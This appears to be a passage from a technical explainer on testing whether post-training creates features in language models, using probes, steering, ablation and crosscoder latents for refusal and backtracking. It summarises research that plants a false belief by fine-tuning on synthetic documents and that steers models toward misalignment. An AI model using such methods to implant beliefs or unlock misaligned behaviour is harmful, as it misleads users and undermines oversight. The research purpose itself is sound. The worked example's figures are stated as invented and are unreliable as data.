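The base model's value is only 6% of the chat model's with the official template, so the latent looks new, but 67% with plain labels, so it looks mostly shared. If the base model lacked the feature, its value should be low in both columns. This comparison requires a second set of prompts but no further training.

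Researchers could also train the base model's embeddings for the template tokens while keeping all other weights fixed. If this made the base model's activations resemble the chat model's, unfamiliar tokens would explain much of the original difference. The training data would have to be ordinary conversations without refusals. Otherwise, the new embeddings could work like a hidden system prompt that makes the model cautious, and the result would be weak evidence about whether the base model could already understand the conversation.

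### Who wrote the text?

Even with a familiar template, the base model may be processing text that it would be unlikely to generate. Minder and colleagues, for example, measured KL divergence on 512 conversations in which the chat model had generated the replies. The base model will assign some of the wording in those replies a lower probability than the chat model does, and an activation difference on those words could reflect the unfamiliar style.

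Chat-written text can also make the models look more alike. The KL divergence between the unaltered base activations and the chat model was more than three times as large over the early tokens as over whole responses. This is probably because a few sentences of polite, organised advice give a base model enough context to predict more text in an assistant's style. Averaging over a long reply therefore understates the difference at its start.

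Replies written by the base model would have the opposite bias, since the chat model would be processing text it rarely produces. Delta-Crosscoder's training data includes replies from both models, which reduces dependence on either one. Reporting results separately for each model's replies would show whether a supposed chat-only latent appears in both sets or only when the base model processes the chat model's replies.

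## What can probes and steering show about where a feature came from?

Once researchers have chosen a reference checkpoint and a prompt format, they can run four tests on a feature that post-training supposedly created. Each test can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to where the feature came from.

| Test | What success supports | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the base model | The information is present | Another layer, token, prompt or probe might reveal it |
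| Add the chat direction to the base model | Later layers can respond to it | The feature may be present but unconnected to the behaviour |
| Add the base direction to the chat model | The chat model responds to something the base model represents | The feature may have rotated, or the vector may be a poor estimate |
| Ablate the direction in each model | That model relies on the direction | The model may have a backup, or may rarely show the behaviour |

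### Probes

A probe tests for presence, as long as it reads the information from the activations instead of working it out itself. The usual check is the comparison with random labels, which Barez and colleagues express as selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on a control task

The control task's random labels have to depend on something that recurs in the test set, such as the first verb of the request, because no probe can predict random labels on completely new inputs. Suppose a linear probe separates harmful from harmless requests with 95% accuracy and scores 60% on the control task. Its selectivity is the difference, 35 points. A large nonlinear probe might score 97% and 90%, which is more accurate, but a selectivity of 7 points is weaker evidence because the probe can learn almost any labelling.

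Barez and colleagues also suggest comparing the result with a probe trained on random representations. An untrained copy of the network would work well because its activations still depend on the words in the prompt. If a probe trained on the untrained copy also detects harmful requests, it is probably picking up words such as "bomb".

A successful harm probe on the base model is evidence against the claim that post-training created a harm feature, though it doesn't show that the base model connects harm with refusing. A failed probe on the base model is more informative if the same kind of probe works on the chat model, because the labels and the training method must be adequate.

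### How steering can force a behaviour

Adding a vector can put a model's activations in a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a related intervention in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They found departures from natural activations with three common types of intervention, including one based on a difference in means.

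The departure is harmless if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For example, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the output of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. But the departure can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a computation that natural inputs don't trigger. If that pathway produces a refusal, the experiment appears to succeed even though the model never refuses that way on its own.

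Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to know which successful interventions were misleading. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Two common measures of how far an intervention pushes activations from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting the misleading interventions on one of the two tasks, and never much better than chance on the other.

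Checking later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding later neurons within the ranges they take on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. This weakened or reversed the answer if it depended on unusual activity. The check was good at finding pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

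In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one intervention that Liu and Chen had optimised to change the answer while avoiding the main directions of variation. Hidden pathways may therefore be a smaller problem for a simple difference in means than for a vector trained to produce the behaviour. Researchers could apply the same check to a base model that sometimes refuses, by adding the chat direction while holding the model's neurons within the ranges they take during its own refusals.

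Steering can also work through a model's ordinary computation when the original model lacked the feature. Kassem and colleagues studied a Llama chat model that had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents to learn the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The model from before this fine-tuning rejected the claim, but endorsed it when steered along the direction that Delta-Crosscoder had found.

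The direction may combine things the original model already represented, such as hot ovens and agreement. Asking the steered model about other temperatures would show whether it had adopted the false belief about ovens or would agree to any claim about baking. Kassem and colleagues interpret successful steering towards misalignment as a sign that the original model already had a latent capability for it. By the same reasoning, the original model would already have had the false belief about ovens.

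In another, more informative example of theirs, a model had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences, and the recovered direction made the original model express affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The original model could respond to the general idea of liking animals, but the specific preference for cats did not transfer.

### Why a transfer can fail

A base direction may fail to steer the chat model because the researcher estimated it badly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares three ways of extracting steering vectors from activations with a method that keeps the model's weights fixed and trains one constant vector per layer on examples of the desired behaviour. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the best extracted vectors scored 0.17 for adherence to the behaviour, and the trained vectors scored 0.68. Many failures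 of extracted vectors therefore come from the extraction method.

Gröger and colleagues also measured how precise a trained vector has to be. It kept at least 90% of its effect when they rotated it by up to 34 degrees, and at least half when they rotated it by up to 50 degrees. Shortening it to 0.80 and 0.61 of its original length had about the same effects. These limits nearly match because a vector rotated by 34 or 50 degrees has a component of 0.83 or 0.64 of its length along the original direction. Rotation may therefore weaken the effect mainly by shrinking this component, in which case a longer vector could compensate. But when they rotated one trait's vector towards another's, it lost half its effect by 26 degrees, so the direction of rotation matters too.

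OLMo's base and chat refusal directions are about 81 degrees apart, far outside these limits. We would expect transfer to fail at that angle whether post-training had rotated the feature or the two directions represented different things, so we can't tell from the angle which happened.

Training a vector avoids many false negatives but can produce false positives. Two of the behaviours were an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, which no model could have learned in pretraining. Trained vectors still scored 0.83 on them, so the vectors must have stored some of the new information. Gröger and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly draws on expertise the model already has, but these two cases show that success with a constant vector isn't enough to establish that conclusion. The researchers suggest testing on unseen inputs, where a vector that has only memorised its examples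 should fail.

A trained vector can also be informative when it fails. If changing the weights produces a behavior and a trained vector doesn't, the model probably lacks something that the vector can't supply. At an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, after 9 billion training tokens, a small weight update was enough to make the model answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, constant vectors worked for 38 to 41.

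Comparing the feature with others in the same pair of models is also useful. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* moved whole activations that represent facts between base and post-trained models. Transfer from base to post-trained models almost always worked, while transfer the other way often failed, which is the reverse of the pattern for refusal. This makes it less likely that a base model's refusal directions fail in a post-trained model only because base-model activations in general don't work there.

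### Controls for steering and ablation

A steering experiment needs, as controls, random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes. That length should be a fixed fraction of the steered model's activation length. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, so a vector of fixed length would disturb the base model more.

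Random directions are a weaker control for ablation. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/2,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it does almost nothing. A fairer control is a direction for an unrelated concept that accounts for about as much of the activation as the refusal direction does. If removing the refusal direction reduces refusals and removing the control direction does not, the model relies on something along the refusal direction. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a direction can also damage other concepts or leave part of the target concept behind.

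A null comparison shows how often the whole procedure gives a false alarm. Kassem and colleagues ran an easy version on two identical copies. A harder version would compare two chat models that went through the same post-training with different random seeds. Any feature that the tests identify as new in only one of them is probably an error, or at least not something the training recipe reliably creates.

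### Backtracking in reasoning models

Backtracking in reasoning models is a case that doesn't involve refusal or personas. These models write out long working before they answer, and they often drop one line of reasoning and try another, frequently after the word "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behavior in Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it.

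They ran both models on the same text, written by the reasoning model, and recorded activations at layer 10. For each model, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation over all the text from the average activation shortly before backtracking. The best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. A vector taken from the word "Wait" worked less well.

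The base model's vector reliably made the reasoning model backtrack, about as well as the reasoning model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This is good evidence that the base model already had the feature but did not yet use it for backtracking.

The control experiments support this. Vectors for other reasoning steps, such as deduction, had much weaker effects on the reasoning model, as did its average activation. Random noise noticeably increased the use of "Wait", though much less than the backtracking vector did, so a comparison with no vector would have overstated the effect. The base model's vector also didn't point towards the output vectors for "wait" or "but", so it wasn't simply making those words more likely.

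However, the direction performed poorly as a probe. It was active across much of the text, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Ward and colleagues conclude that it is one of several signals behind backtracking and may represent something more abstract.

Their measure of backtracking also favours the reasoning model, because it counts the words "wait" and "hmm". A base model that wrote "Actually, that's wrong" would score zero. When the team checked the keyword method on the reasoning model, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the flagged sentences were backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering tested. Some of the measured increase may therefore be the model writing "Wait" more often without changing its approach.

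*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a direction for stated confidence also controls backtracking in three reasoning models, but a backtracking direction doesn't control stated confidence. Confidence could therefore plausibly be the abstract concept, though someone would have to look for it in the base model. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models and 3% to 15% of those from comparison models. Self-correction can therefore occur without reasoning training, although the comparison models weren't base models.

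Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested more of the difference between such models. They used small SAEs to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, then trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, its activations determine which vector to add. The team measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

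recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Four models trained by reinforcement learning had an average recovery of about 76% over three sets of mathematics problems. Four that DeepSeek had trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning averaged only about 8%. (The paper's headline figure of 11% matches the average when QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included.) The fairest comparison is between three models that share a base model and reach similar final scores:

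| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | Supervised fine-tuning | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |

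Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model already knows, while supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning teaches new steps. The claim about reinforcement learning is weaker for large models on harder problems, where about half of the gap remains. The claim about fine-tuning depends on the vectors being good enough, and the authors accept that better training might recover more.

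In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the team replaced the trained vectors with random ones of the same length. Recovery fell from about 77% to −28% and −13%, so the directions clearly mattered. Choosing the kind of step at random still recovered 20% to 28%, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on picking the right kind. Because the team trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's tokens, the vectors may have added information as well as revealed what was already in the base model, though there were too few of them to store the answers.

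The last row of the table is the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. Even trained vectors didn't make this base model reason better, so the failure to induce backtracking in it probably wasn't due only to a badly extracted vector. The two results are consistent if the base model could already detect that something in the text called for a change of approach, and fine-tuning taught it to respond by backtracking.

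### Testing one refusal latent

To test whether post-training created a feature, a researcher could take these steps:

1. State the claim, the reference checkpoint and the prompt formats.
2. Check that the latent isn't an artefact of the diffing method.
3. Probe the base model, with a control task.
4. Steer each model with the other's direction and with random vectors.
5. Ablate the direction in each model.
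6. Repeat the tests on two nearly identical models.

Latent 70149 in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B is chat-only and activates on requests for harmful instructions. The claim is that the base model lacks this feature, whether the prompt uses the official template or plain labels. The latent is real, but the results that follow are invented.

For the second step, the researcher applies Latent Scaling separately to the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors. A high ratio for the reconstructions would suggest Latent Decoupling, and a high ratio for the errors would suggest Complete Shrinkage. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.5 for the reconstructions and below 0.2 for the errors. A latent with ratios of 0.3 and 0.05 would pass, but a rotated version of the feature could still be present in the base model.

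The probe needs matched requests, such as how to build a bomb and how to defuse one. The researcher trains it on requests about weapons and drugs and tests it on requests about fraud and hacking, so that it can't score well by relying on a few words. With plain labels, it scores 90% on the base model and 58% on the control task. The base model therefore distinguishes these requests, so the claim as stated is false. The difference in mean activations between the harmful and harmless requests has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the latent's chat direction.

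Next, the researcher adds each vector to both models, scaled to the same fraction of the receiving model's activations, and counts refusals of harmless requests:

| Vector added | Base model refuses | Chat model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% |
| Random | 4% | 3% |
| Base direction | 5% | 40% |
| Latent's chat direction | 35% | 90% |

As with backtracking, the base direction causes refusals only in the chat model. The chat direction also causes refusals in the base model, but steering may be forcing them through activity that doesn't occur when the base model refuses by itself. A researcher can test this by holding later neurons within the ranges they take during the base model's own refusals. If the steered refusal rate then drops from 35% to 6%, for example, most of the steered refusals depended on activity outside those ranges.

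The ablation prompts should all be requests for harmful instructions. The same crosscoder has another chat-only latent, 20384, that responds to stereotypes and is inactive on a question about building a bomb, so hateful prompts would hide the effect of removing 70149. Ablating the base direction lowers the base model's refusal rate only from 30% to 29%. Ablating the latent's direction in the chat model lowers its refusal rate from 95% to 60%, while ablating an unrelated direction of similar strength leaves it at 94%. The chat model therefore relies on the feature, but there is no sign that the base model does.

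In two chat models trained with different seeds, the corresponding directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. The 70-degree angle between base and chat is therefore much larger than ordinary variation between training runs. Post-training is best described as rotating an existing representation of harmful requests and connecting it to refusal. The original claim would have held up if the probe had failed on the base model at every layer in both formats while succeeding on the chat model, and if a small weight update had enabled the base model to detect these requests and a trained constant vector had not.
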